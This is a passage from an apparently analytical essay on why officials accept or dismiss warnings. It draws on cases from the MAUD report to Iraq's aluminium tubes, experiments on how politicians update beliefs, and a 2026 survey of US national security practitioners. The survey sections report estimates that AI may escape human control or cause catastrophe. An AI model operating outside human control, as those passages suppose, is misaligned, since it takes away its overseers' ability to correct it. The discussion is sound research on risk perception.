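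This account rests on fewer sources than it seems to. The Department of Energy adapted its pages from one of its own official histories and took its quotations from Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962). Richard Hewlett had access to classified files as chief historian of the Atomic Energy Commission, but by his own account the commission's officials could alter his text. Oliphant is the only source for the story of the safe, though others have often repeated it. The archive can establish who had the report and when, but not why Briggs kept quiet.

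### Lord Cherwell and the German rocket

Lord Cherwell, an Oxford physicist turned politician who advised Churchill, accepted the idea of an atomic bomb early. Just before the MAUD report appeared, he warned Churchill that the owner of a uranium plant could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". The MAUD scientists wanted to work with the Americans, but Cherwell would not press the Americans to build a plant because he did not want Britain at their mercy. Brown describes Churchill's loyalty to Cherwell as unbounded.

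Two years later, the same man refused to believe in the V-2 rocket. Reports of a large German rocket reached London from December 1942. In March 1943, hidden microphones picked up two captured German generals discussing one. In June, reconnaissance aircraft photographed Peenemünde, a research site on the Baltic coast. In the photographs, R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, saw what he took to be a rocket lying on its side.

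Churchill's Defence Committee met on 29 June to decide what to do. Cherwell argued that the object was probably a dummy, meant to distract the British from some other weapon, such as a pilotless aircraft. Jones, his former student, argued that it was real. Churchill sided with Jones, and on the night of 17 August nearly 600 bombers attacked Peenemünde. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September 1944.

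Cherwell had technical reasons for doubting the German rocket. British experts knew about solid-fuel rockets, and one that could reach London from the Continent would have to be enormous. The investigators who believed in it suggested a weight of 60 tons or more, with a warhead of several tons, which Cherwell thought impractical. The Germans had used liquid fuel, and the actual rocket, the V-2, weighed about 13 tons and carried roughly one ton of explosive. Cherwell's doubts about a rocket as large as the investigators described were justified, but he wrongly inferred that there was no rocket at all. He was also right about pilotless aircraft, because V-1 flying bombs began to land in June 1944, three months before the first V-2.

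His hoax theory raises the same problem as the habitual alarmist discussed earlier. If the Germans would have put out a dummy even without a real rocket, a photograph of a rocket is weak evidence that one exists. This argument is fair against a single photograph but much weaker against the combination of photographs, agents' reports and the private conversation of prisoners who did not know they were being overheard, because the Germans would have had to arrange all of them.

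Much of the vivid detail in accounts of the meeting comes from *Most Secret War*, the memoir of Jones, who won the argument. Official minutes of such a meeting can record what Cherwell argued, but not how sure he was. However sure he was, his resistance did not stop the raid, so the V-2 is a rather poor example of a sceptic blocking a warning.

### The Soviet bomb that was due in 1953

In July 1949 American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the analysts' earliest date. The CIA still gave the same two dates in a memorandum of 20 September. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the test, and a panel chaired by Vannevar Bush was examining the evidence. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

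The agencies had given officials no correct warning to discount. They had few sources inside the Soviet programme. They also assumed that the Soviets were short of uranium and would need years to solve problems the Americans had already solved. They did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime project at Los Alamos, had been passing the solutions to Moscow. Brown thinks Fuchs's spying explains much of the Soviet success. The British and Americans exposed him only in February 1950.

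Like the analysts, many of their readers mistakenly believed that America held an atomic secret. Brown points out that atomic scientists had said publicly since the end of the war that there was no such secret, only technical and industrial obstacles. Bush and Conant had told the Secretary of War in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Officials could therefore have found a different prior, but it is less certain that it would have given them a better date, because the Soviet bomb came later than the 1944 forecast, read literally, implied.

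The belief persisted despite the evidence against it. According to Brown, many Americans still hoped for lasting nuclear superiority after the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. In January of that year, just after leaving office, Truman said he was not convinced that the Soviets had the bomb, even though his government had shown him the radioactive dust more than three years earlier. The 1949 estimate was a failure of collection and judgement by its producers, but Truman's remark looks much more like filtering by the recipient.

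### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers that would reason, understand speech and translate languages. Many Americans and Europeans already thought the plan would probably work, because Japanese companies had beaten American and European companies in cars and were overtaking them in memory chips, and the same ministry received much of the credit.

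In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and argued that the United States needed a national response. Feigenbaum had also helped found companies that sold expert systems, the kind of AI program that would benefit from such a response.

The United States and Britain both responded to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion extra on computing research over the next decade. The British government formed a committee after British delegates returned from Tokyo, and this led to the Alvey programme, which had a budget of about £350 million, most of it public money. The Japanese project ended in 1992. It had built some fast machines for running logic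 programs, but nothing like the computers its planners had described, and the Japanese ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Recipients had treated a plan as a capability. The Tokyo announcement was good evidence of what Japanese officials wanted but weak evidence of what their engineers could do. The same is largely true of the 2030 date in the American threat assessment of March 2026. Japan's record in cars and chips was also weak evidence, because Japanese firms had excelled there at improving existing products, whereas no one knew how to build a computer that could hold a conversation.

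It is harder to show that the warning caused the spending. *Strategic Computing*, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the DARPA programme, describes managers who had their own reasons for a large push into machine intelligence. Fear of Japanese competition helped them win support for it. British AI researchers had wanted money since a critical report in 1973 led the government to cut their funding. When officials already want to do something, a foreign threat may change their public arguments more than their views. The spending also trained people and paid for useful research, so the money wasted on this false alarm was well below the total spent.

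### The aluminium tubes

Early in 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Its analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Centrifuge specialists at the US Energy Department disagreed. The tubes had the same dimensions as those in an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

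In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American intelligence assessment, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and cited the tubes as a main piece of evidence. The Energy Department dissented about the tubes but accepted the overall conclusion on other grounds. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from both judgments. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had already said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. In March 2003 international inspectors told the UN Security Council that the evidence supported the rocket explanation. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and investigators found no active nuclear programme afterwards.

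Iraq might well have ordered such tubes whether it had a secret centrifuge programme or only wanted more rockets. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to one, which made the order weak evidence of a centrifuge programme. The CIA's case depended on secondary arguments, such as that the specifications were needlessly strict for a rocket.

President George W. Bush and British Prime Minister Tony Blair both believed that Saddam Hussein would never change. This belief is central to *The mother of all post-mortems*, political scientist Robert Jervis's (2017) review of the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation led by Sir John Chilcot. Jervis finds that intelligence agencies in both countries expressed too much certainty, and that leaders then dismissed the uncertainty that remained. British intelligence judged one source credible while noting that the glass spheres of poison gas he described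 closely resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

The best evidence of filtering is the reports that had no effect. Jervis writes that both countries' agencies correctly judged that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after he fell. The leaders set aside these judgements, which complicated the case for war, while relying on reports from the same agencies that supported it. Few historical cases allow such a close comparison of how the same recipients treated welcome and unwelcome reports at the same time.

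A low action threshold explains some of this. Jervis says the attacks of 11 September 2001 made leaders less willing to run risks. Internal documents show that neither government expected Saddam to arm terrorists soon, but both feared that he might eventually. But a low threshold cannot explain why leaders ignored the warning about governing Iraq. That warning concerned the cost of acting, and under the threshold formula a higher cost should have made them slower to invade.

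Jervis is also puzzled that neither American nor British agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating with inspectors and they were still finding no weapons programmes. He suspects that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers had realised that war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious, unbiased work. He says the same may have been true in Britain. He also writes that Iraq taught everyone that "things that are plausible are not always true".

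### Whose fault is a failed warning?

Scholars who compare such cases disagree about whether to blame recipients or producers. Jervis attributes much of the problem to leaders' needs. Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises his argument that presidents need certainty to sell a policy to the public and to sleep at night, and so convince themselves that their policy beats the alternatives in every respect, though there is no reason to expect that it would. Even good news can be unwelcome. When the CIA told Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, it undermined his reason for fighting.

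Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, think scholars blame a lack of political will too readily. They studied warnings about violent conflict and mass atrocities. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because the recipient doubts the source, the content is poor, or the warning arrives in an unsuitable form or at a bad time. They advise people who produce warnings to get to know the recipients who matter. They also argue that an organisation that cannot credibly recommend what to do should concentrate on excellent reporting, because weak recommendations damage its credibility.

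The MAUD report supports Meyer and Otto's view. It came from scientists the recipients respected, included a plan they could check, and changed the minds of men who had been thinking of stopping. Johnson's response to the CIA supports Jervis's view, since probably no wording would have made him welcome the agency's conclusion. The difference may be how much each recipient had already committed. Bush had little to lose by changing his mind about uranium, and Roosevelt could accept a very uncertain briefing because he was authorising only research, but Johnson already had troops in Vietnam.

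Erik Dahl argues in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that officials prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical intelligence and are receptive to it, whereas broad strategic warnings rarely suffice. The contrast between Einstein's letter and the MAUD report supports him, as does the decision to bomb Peenemünde, a specific site that appeared in photographs. The Fifth Generation is a counterexample, because a very general warning led to large programmes in two countries. But Dahl was writing about attacks, and funding research that researchers already want is much easier than moving a fleet or arresting a suspect.

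The aluminium tubes case met both of Dahl's conditions, since the intelligence was specific to the millimetre and the leaders were extremely receptive. His theory helps explain when officials act, but not whether they should, and Meyer and Otto's advice likewise works for a producer who is persuasive but wrong. Dahl's theory also cannot be proved wrong if a historian decides that a leader was receptive because he acted. Testing it requires evidence of receptiveness from before the warning arrived, such as Darwin's letter about Bush and Conant.

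### Impressions, commitments and pressure

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo examines which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies notice when they judge an enemy's intentions. She compares British views of Nazi Germany with American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She finds a pattern she calls selective attention. Leaders give great weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions of their opponents, and read it through the theories they already hold. Intelligence agencies rely more on what they are organised to count, such as weapons and troops.

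Iraq fits her account of leaders well. Shortly before the war, Blair told Parliament that Saddam had undergone "no fundamental change of heart or mind", a judgement of character that no inspection could refute. Churchill's decision on the bomb fits less closely. He acted on what people around him told him before the official papers arrived, but the question was technical and Cherwell was an expert. Bush's case fits poorly, because he began work in response to a written draft before Oliphant arrived in person. Her theory concerns intentions, and it seems weaker where a recipient can have someone check the physics.

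Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, asks why a leader would try to change an intelligence assessment when he could ignore it. No law obliges a leader to take analysts' advice, and pressuring them risks a scandal. Rovner explains such interference by domestic politics. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs allies, and the public finds intelligence agencies' support unusually persuasive because the agencies control secrets. The leader can threaten or reward analysts directly, or signal which answer he would like.

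Rovner distinguishes politicisation from neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence or pick out the convenient parts, and from excessive harmony, in which leaders and intelligence agencies don't challenge each other. He accepts the psychological explanation of neglect, that people struggle to absorb information that contradicts their strong beliefs, but not the psychological explanation of politicisation. He tests his theory on three pairs of cases: Johnson's early and later treatment of intelligence on Vietnam; the Nixon and Ford administrations on Soviet forces, including the Team B exercise, in which outsiders challenged the CIA's estimates; and the American and British governments before the Iraq war. He concludes that domestic politics explains politicisation better than leaders' personalities or the way agencies are organised.

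The dates in the Iraq case support Rovner only in part. CIA analysts linked the tubes to centrifuges in the spring of 2001, well before the White House began its public case for war, so public commitment cannot have caused the original mistake. In 2005 a presidential commission reported finding no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements. But Jervis's suspicion about the last months before the war is close to what Rovner would predict. By then both leaders had committed themselves, and both had pushed their agencies into publishing reports that helped make the case for war. Officials can give in to pressure without being ordered to, so an inquiry that asks analysts whether they felt pressed may well miss it.

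CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) lists the charge that the agencies slanted the Iraq estimate among the disputes that still troubled the agency more than a decade later. In the Wilson Quarterly's summary, Jervis argues that people make such charges too easily. A leader who sends an estimate back with hard questions may want better work or a different answer, and Jervis suspects that observers judge which it is by their own view of the policy. Rovner's dates can partly help distinguish the two motives. Hard questions are more suspicious if they begin after the leader has made a public promise, and if he asks them only about the estimates that contradict it.

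It would be easy to misclassify the Soviet estimate of 1949 as a case of excessive harmony, the third category. Analysts and officials agreed and were wrong, but they may have agreed because neither group knew about Fuchs, not because anyone was reluctant to disagree. To establish excessive harmony, a historian would have to find someone who had doubts and withheld them.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

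All these cases are famous because of how they ended. Jervis points out that although the Iraq Inquiry denied relying on hindsight, it would not have existed if the war had gone well. If Saddam had possessed the weapons, few people would have cared that the agencies were overconfident and had trusted poor sources, even though the reasoning would have been just as bad. After the United States did not foresee the 1974 coup in Portugal, Congress complained of an intelligence failure, and Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, asked, "Why the hell should we know better than the government that's being overthrown?"

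The same thought experiment applies to Briggs. If separating uranium had proved impossible in wartime, his caution would now look prudent, and Oliphant would be a forgotten enthusiast who had tried to divert scientists from radar. Yet Briggs would have known the same things in August 1941. Overestimates also tend to escape scrutiny when things turn out well. The Allies were badly wrong about the German bomb programme, but they won the war, and their governments held no major inquiry into why they had believed in it.

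Scholars can reduce the problem by studying successful warnings as well as failures. Dahl includes the battle of Midway, which the US Navy won after breaking Japanese codes, and a terrorist plot against New York landmarks that the FBI stopped in 1993. Rovner compares leaders who ignored intelligence with leaders who distorted it. Neither approach recovers the false warnings that officials rightly dismissed. Officials seldom record why they set aside an implausible report, and nobody looks for the file when the predicted event doesn't happen.

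The MAUD papers contain a rare record of scientists correctly rejecting a report and giving their reasons. They had received a paper from the United States in which the chemist George Kistiakowsky argued that an atomic bomb would do very little damage, because most of its energy would go into heating the surrounding air. Kistiakowsky was a capable scientist and his conclusion was reassuring, but it contradicted what they believed. Rudolf Peierls, Geoffrey Taylor and two colleagues, one of them Klaus Fuchs, calculated how the blast would spread and showed that he was wrong. Readers who doubt that the scientists were open-minded can check their equations to see whether the rejection was justified.

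## Experiments on how politicians and officials use evidence

Experimenters can ask recipients what they believe before showing them a report, whereas historians have to guess. They can also randomly assign who reads which version. Most of the experiments so far concern schools, welfare programmes and taxes rather than AI, and most participants were local politicians or mid-level officials. Some experiments found that officials misread evidence they disliked, while others found that officials changed their minds largely in line with the evidence.

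### Danish councillors and a table with one right answer

In November 2014, political scientists emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part in their survey. It began with three questions about whether public or private suppliers should deliver public services, a constant dispute in Danish local politics. Later, each councillor saw a table of user satisfaction with two schools, or with two suppliers of road maintenance, and had to pick the better performer. The researchers told everyone that the figures were fictitious. The table gave raw numbers, so councillors had to work out the rates themselves. One school had satisfied 84 percent of parents and the other 75 percent.

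When the table labelled the suppliers A and B, 73 to 77 percent of councillors answered correctly, and their views on privatisation made no difference. Those views strongly affected the answers when the labels were public and private. The researchers estimate that 84 to 98 percent of councillors answered correctly if their preferred kind of supplier had done better, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views the table most contradicted. The lower end of that range is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. The researchers later ran the same survey on 1,006 ordinary Danes and found a bias about as large.

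It seems most likely that some councillors guessed from the label without doing the division, or noticed an unwelcome answer and looked for a reason to reject it. Both would count as filtering, but the first would be much easier to fix, by printing the percentages. The researchers could not entirely exclude the possibility that sound reasoning from experience might also produce some of this pattern, since a councillor who has seen many good public schools has reason to doubt that a private one is better. But the question was which school did better in the table, and experience of other schools has no bearing on that.

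Another experiment with the same councillors tested the researchers' expectation that more evidence would help. The councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using success rates for one, three or five kinds of injury. The better provider succeeded about 83 percent of the time on every kind, and the other about 75 percent. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The gap also grew when the public provider was better, but not by a statistically significant amount.

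The gap grew mainly because the extra evidence helped supporters, who were already more accurate. They improved from an estimated 77 to 92 percent correct, while opponents changed little. The experiment cannot distinguish between several explanations, including that five sets of figures were too much to take in or that opponents worked harder to avoid the conclusion. Even so, the result gives agencies reason to doubt that adding annexes will win over a sceptical minister.

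### Asking politicians to justify themselves

People usually think harder about a judgement when they have to explain it, and earlier studies of students and other members of the public had found that this reduces several biases. Researchers therefore tested this on 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public, using a similar table about care for the elderly. They told some participants beforehand that they would have to write an argument aimed at someone who thought the other supplier was better.

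| Estimated share who identified the better supplier | Table contradicts their views | Table supports their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Politicians, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |

Requiring people to justify their answers seems to have reduced the public's bias, though that result was only marginally significant. It clearly increased the politicians' bias. Laziness is an unlikely explanation for that increase, because in a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answers spent 21 percent longer reading the information.

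The researchers suspect that politicians learn this on the job, because voters punish those who change their minds. A request for reasons then prompts them to defend a position rather than examine it. Consistent with this, the requirement had no effect on councillors first elected a year earlier, and the whole increase came from those who had served at least five years. The experienced councillors tended to cite the table's figures when these supported their views, and more often brought up other considerations, such as fairness or the likely training of staff, when they did not. But the researchers had not designed the experiment to compare new and experienced politicians, so this comparison is only suggestive.

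The wording of the request probably matters too, because it invited debate by asking what participants would emphasise to persuade an opponent that they were right. Other forms of accountability may work better on politicians. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2015) sent letters to US state legislators warning them that false statements could damage their reputations and cost them votes, and those legislators were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. A televised committee hearing on AI resembles the Danish request. A written estimate that someone will later compare with what happened is closer to the letters, because it gives the writer a reason to be accurate.

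### Officials who changed their minds

Nathan Lee (2022) surveyed US state and local policymakers and gave them established expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops and rent control. Evidence for needle exchanges is awkward for many Republicans, as is evidence against rent control for many Democrats. Policymakers in both parties moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

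The largest experiments on updating took place in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited officials from 2,150 municipalities through conferences run by a national association of local governments. In the first experiment, 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They answered in standard deviations, a measure of spread, and learned for comparison that an extra year of high school in Brazil raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations. They then had a chance to see the result of a trial from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, and could revise their estimates.

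When officials revised their estimates, they gave on average about two thirds of the weight to their prior and one third to the trial's result. A mayor who expected an effect of 0.6 and read about a trial that found 0.3 would revise to about 0.5, and a colleague who expected 0.2 would revise to about 0.23. Reading the same trial would shrink the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.27.

Responses varied a lot around the average. About 28 percent of officials did not change their estimates at all, 15 percent moved away from the trial's result and 13 percent overshot it. Rounding explains some of this, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. Indifference probably does not explain why some officials kept their estimates, since 99 percent of participants were willing to give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for a result. The typical official offered 45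 of her 100 tickets.

Officials gave larger trials more weight, but the difference was much smaller than the sample sizes justified. The Colombian trial had a sample of 1,420 and the Jamaican trial had 130. Under some simplifying assumptions, a Bayesian would have given the Colombian trial about 11 times as much weight, relative to her prior, as the Jamaican one. The officials gave it less than twice as much. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the officials trusted the large trial too little or the small one too much.

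The second experiment measured what mayors did as well as what they believed. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to raise revenue. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their town was sending reminders. In the control group, 32 percent of towns were. Attending the session raised the probability by an estimated 10 percentage points, which implies an average increase of about 4 points across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend.

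This is unusually good evidence that information can change policy, though Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked by reminding mayors about tax collection, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. They also chose a policy that was inexpensive, easy to carry out and not obviously controversial. Acting on it had very little downside, so under the threshold formula even a small change in belief could be enough. The downside is far larger for an official considering whether to delay the release of an American AI model.

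### Why the results differ

The Danish and Brazilian politicians answered different kinds of question. Danish councillors had to do some arithmetic to choose between two suppliers, and the choice gave them no way to express a partial change of mind. Brazilian officials read a single number and could move their estimates part of the way towards it. People can make arithmetic errors that favour the conclusion they prefer, but a plainly stated result is hard to misread, even if they then give it little weight.

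Identity probably matters as well. Privatisation divides the Danish parties, while Brazilian politicians had less reason to feel that the size of an effect on children's test scores threatened their loyalties. But identity probably isn't the whole explanation, because Lee's policymakers updated their beliefs about needle exchanges and rent control, which are partisan subjects. Lee told them directly what experts had found, which is another reason to think the form of the question mattered. Repeating the Danish experiment with the percentages already worked out would test this directly.

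The effect of stakes is harder to assess. Danish councillors faced no consequences for choosing the wrong fictitious school, so some may have used the question to show which side they were on. That suggests officials would be more careful when errors have consequences. In Brazil, however, Hjort and colleagues randomly varied the rewards for accurate predictions and found that the size of the reward made no difference to officials' answers. Small prizes are very different from political stakes, which can also work against accuracy. For example, a minister who has promised that her country leads in AI has more to lose than a survey participant from admitting a mistake.

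### Do officials prefer good news?

An official who gives good news more weight than bad will become too optimistic even if both arrive equally often. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 people for this bias, most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or at the banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

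Participants imagined a programme that pays poor families or feeds pupils, in a place where 90 percent of children were already enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects on enrolment, which recorded both what they expected and how sure they were. Vivalt and Coville then showed them hypothetical study results. These were randomly assigned and included a result two percentage points above or below the participant's expectation, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none. (A confidence interval is a range that indicates how precise an estimate is.) Participants then assigned their probabilities again.

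The policymakers initially expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, despite knowing less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups updated their beliefs. They suspect the groups disagreed because they had seen different evidence in the past, not because they reasoned differently about new evidence.

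Across all the groups, the odds that someone would move more than halfway towards the new results were about twice as high after good news than after bad news. Participants also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of both biases over six studies. A typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a Bayesian, and her range of plausible gains would be 31 percent narrower.

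Hjort and colleagues tested for the same preference for good news and found little sign of it. They found no confirmation bias either. If anything, the Brazilian officials gave slightly less weight to results that reinforced an already high or low expectation.

The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. In Vivalt and Coville's data, people moved further toward the new results when the news was good, by about 17 percent of the gap between those results and what they had expected. That estimate includes people who moved a little past the new results or a little away from them. Among the 55 percent of estimates that stayed between the prior and the new results, the difference was about 8 percent of the gap and not statistically significant. The finding about confidence intervals is also fragile, since it was significant in only one of the three main tests.

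Hjort and colleagues' null result is not precise enough to rule out a bias as large as the one Vivalt and Coville report. The larger trials in Hjort and colleagues' study happened to find smaller effects, so officials often had a good reason to give bad news more weight, which could hide a preference for good news. To address this, Hjort and colleagues tested large and small trials separately. They estimated that officials gave good news 10 to 12 percent extra weight, with margins of error that include both zero and 17 percent.

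A more basic objection, from Hjort and colleagues, is that a Bayesian can look biased if her prior does not follow the symmetrical bell curve that these tests assume. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a programme will raise enrolment by 4 points and a 20 percent chance that it will lower it by 1, so on average she expects a gain of 3. She then reads a study whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it reports a gain of 5, she can almost rule out a fall in enrolment, and her expectation rises by 0.98. If it reports a gain of 1, she is unsure which possibility is true, and her expectation falls by 0.59. Both results are 2 points from what she expected, and she follows Bayes' rule each time, but a test for good-news bias would wrongly classify her as biased.

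Vivalt and Coville partly addressed this by repeating their main test on people whose probabilities were consistent with a bell curve, and the bias remained. For the great majority of those people, they also could not reject the hypothesis that the priors were symmetric. But most participants had put all their probability in five or fewer of the 15 available intervals, and a test can easily miss a lopsided belief in such coarse data. The bias may well be real, but it would be unwise to base a theory of government complacency on it.

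### Two experiments about AI

In the main field experiment on AI policy, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, such as one about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent relative to the control group's rate, and stories increased it by 34 percent.

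The experiment measured engagement rather than belief. In a summary reposted by The Living Library, the researchers say they counted whether anyone clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. They call the stories at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but clicks don't show that anyone was persuaded. Someone may open a story about a wrongful arrest and conclude that the problem is bad policing rather than AI. The person who clicked may also have been an assistant. The experiment tests whether a message gets a reader at all, which is an earlier stage than the Danish and Brazilian experiments examine.

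Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with both kinds of message. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that ethical and economic arguments drew equal interest regardless of party. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, likewise says that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. If AI becomes a partisan subject, legislators may start to interpret evidence about it according to their prior beliefs, as Danish councillors did with tables about private schools.

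For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical exchange arguments for about eight weeks. The participants were AI specialists and experienced forecasters, not officials. They estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would kill most of humanity or permanently cripple it. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

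Both sides therefore moved towards each other, but very little. A report would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move the median sceptic to the worried group's final position. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and it had no control group, so the result can't show how much arguments usually move people. It does suggest that disagreement can last without stubborn partisanship or haste, because these participants had weeks to talk and didn't have to please voters.

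### From town halls to classified briefings

The participants in all these experiments differ from the recipients of classified AI assessments. A president or national security adviser seldom studies a table of results. Vivalt and Coville note that senior officials often lack the time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in their sample. Prior beliefs can therefore filter an assessment twice, when an aide reads it and again when her superior hears her account of it.

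The experiments also differ from intelligence work in how much recipients can trust the evidence. Brazilian mayors heard about research from their own association and from well-known universities, and Hjort and colleagues leave open whether less trusted sources would have the same effect. Experimenters also tell participants what kind of evidence they are looking at. An official reading a secret report about a Chinese laboratory may not know how the agency obtained the information, or whether the laboratory wanted the agency to have it. She may be right to give the report less than the one-third weight that mayors gave a published trial.

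The Danish results seem to apply best to AI test scores. An AI evaluation often consists of several tables of success rates under different conditions, so a hurried reader can easily find support for the answer she prefers. Secrecy might reduce this bias if an official feels less need to defend her public statements in a closed meeting. But it also keeps outsiders from correcting her if she misreads the numbers, and her staff may share her views.

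The evidence on good news is much harder to apply, because officials disagree about which news is good. A report that an American model has gained a dangerous ability is bad news for a safety institute, but may please an official who wants to stay ahead of China. The statistical objection applies too. Suppose an official thinks China is probably several months behind but fears it may already be ahead. For the same reason as in the enrolment example, a report of a longer lag could reasonably change her mind more than one of a shorter lag, though a critic who saw only her reactions might call her complacent.

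Neglect of precision is more worrying, because a classified judgement usually rests on fewer and weaker observations than a trial with 1,420 participants. In a follow-up with online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that people came closer to valuing precise results as a Bayesian would when they saw the sample size rather than a confidence interval, though they still fell short. An agency could likewise tell readers how many test runs or independent sources support a claim.

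Officials take some account of uncertainty, at least when they allocate money. Vivalt and Coville also showed 308 participants results from actual studies and asked them to divide real funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Wide confidence intervals on the cash-transfer results reduced that programme's share by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7. Officials who receive an uncertain warning about an AI model may similarly prefer to pay for more testing, if they have that option and there is still time.

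## Surveys of what officials believe about AI

Experiments with councillors and mayors show how people change their minds, but not what national security officials initially believed about AI. To find out, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior National Security Council staff.

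Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 63 percent of respondents expected "AGI-like" systems, defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035. The median forecast for the move to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents thought it would never happen.

Respondents disagreed much more about control. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Answers clustered towards both ends, so few were close to the median.

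Some of that spread may come from the phrase "outside human control", which could mean an agent that escapes a test for an afternoon or a system that nobody can ever switch off. Although 87 percent of respondents put the probability of lost control at 10 percent or more, only 26 percent gave a probability that high to an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most evidently did not think losing control would necessarily kill that many people.

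People who presented the findings sometimes made respondents sound more worried than they were. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought it probably would not. Another speaker said that 70 percent believed AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons. Only 33 percent believed this, and another 37 percent expected it within two or three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey.

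### How much risk officials would accept

IST also asked respondents for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the wealth and strategic advantage of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent, set the limit below 1 percent. Another 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. About a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

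The most quoted result compares these limits with respondents' own estimates of the risk. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, and 61 percent of them put the probability of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one.

The nine respondents whose two answers matched are hard to classify because they chose ranges, so each could have been slightly above or below their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe the limit inconsistently. In the main text it is the most risk society should accept, but in a chart caption it is the risk at which pursuing AI leadership becomes unacceptable. It is safer to say that 45 percent of the 56 thought the risk exceeded their limit. The foreword's claim that "a majority of respondents" were at or above their limits is wrong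 if it means all 111, since about 34 people were.

### One warning, many readers

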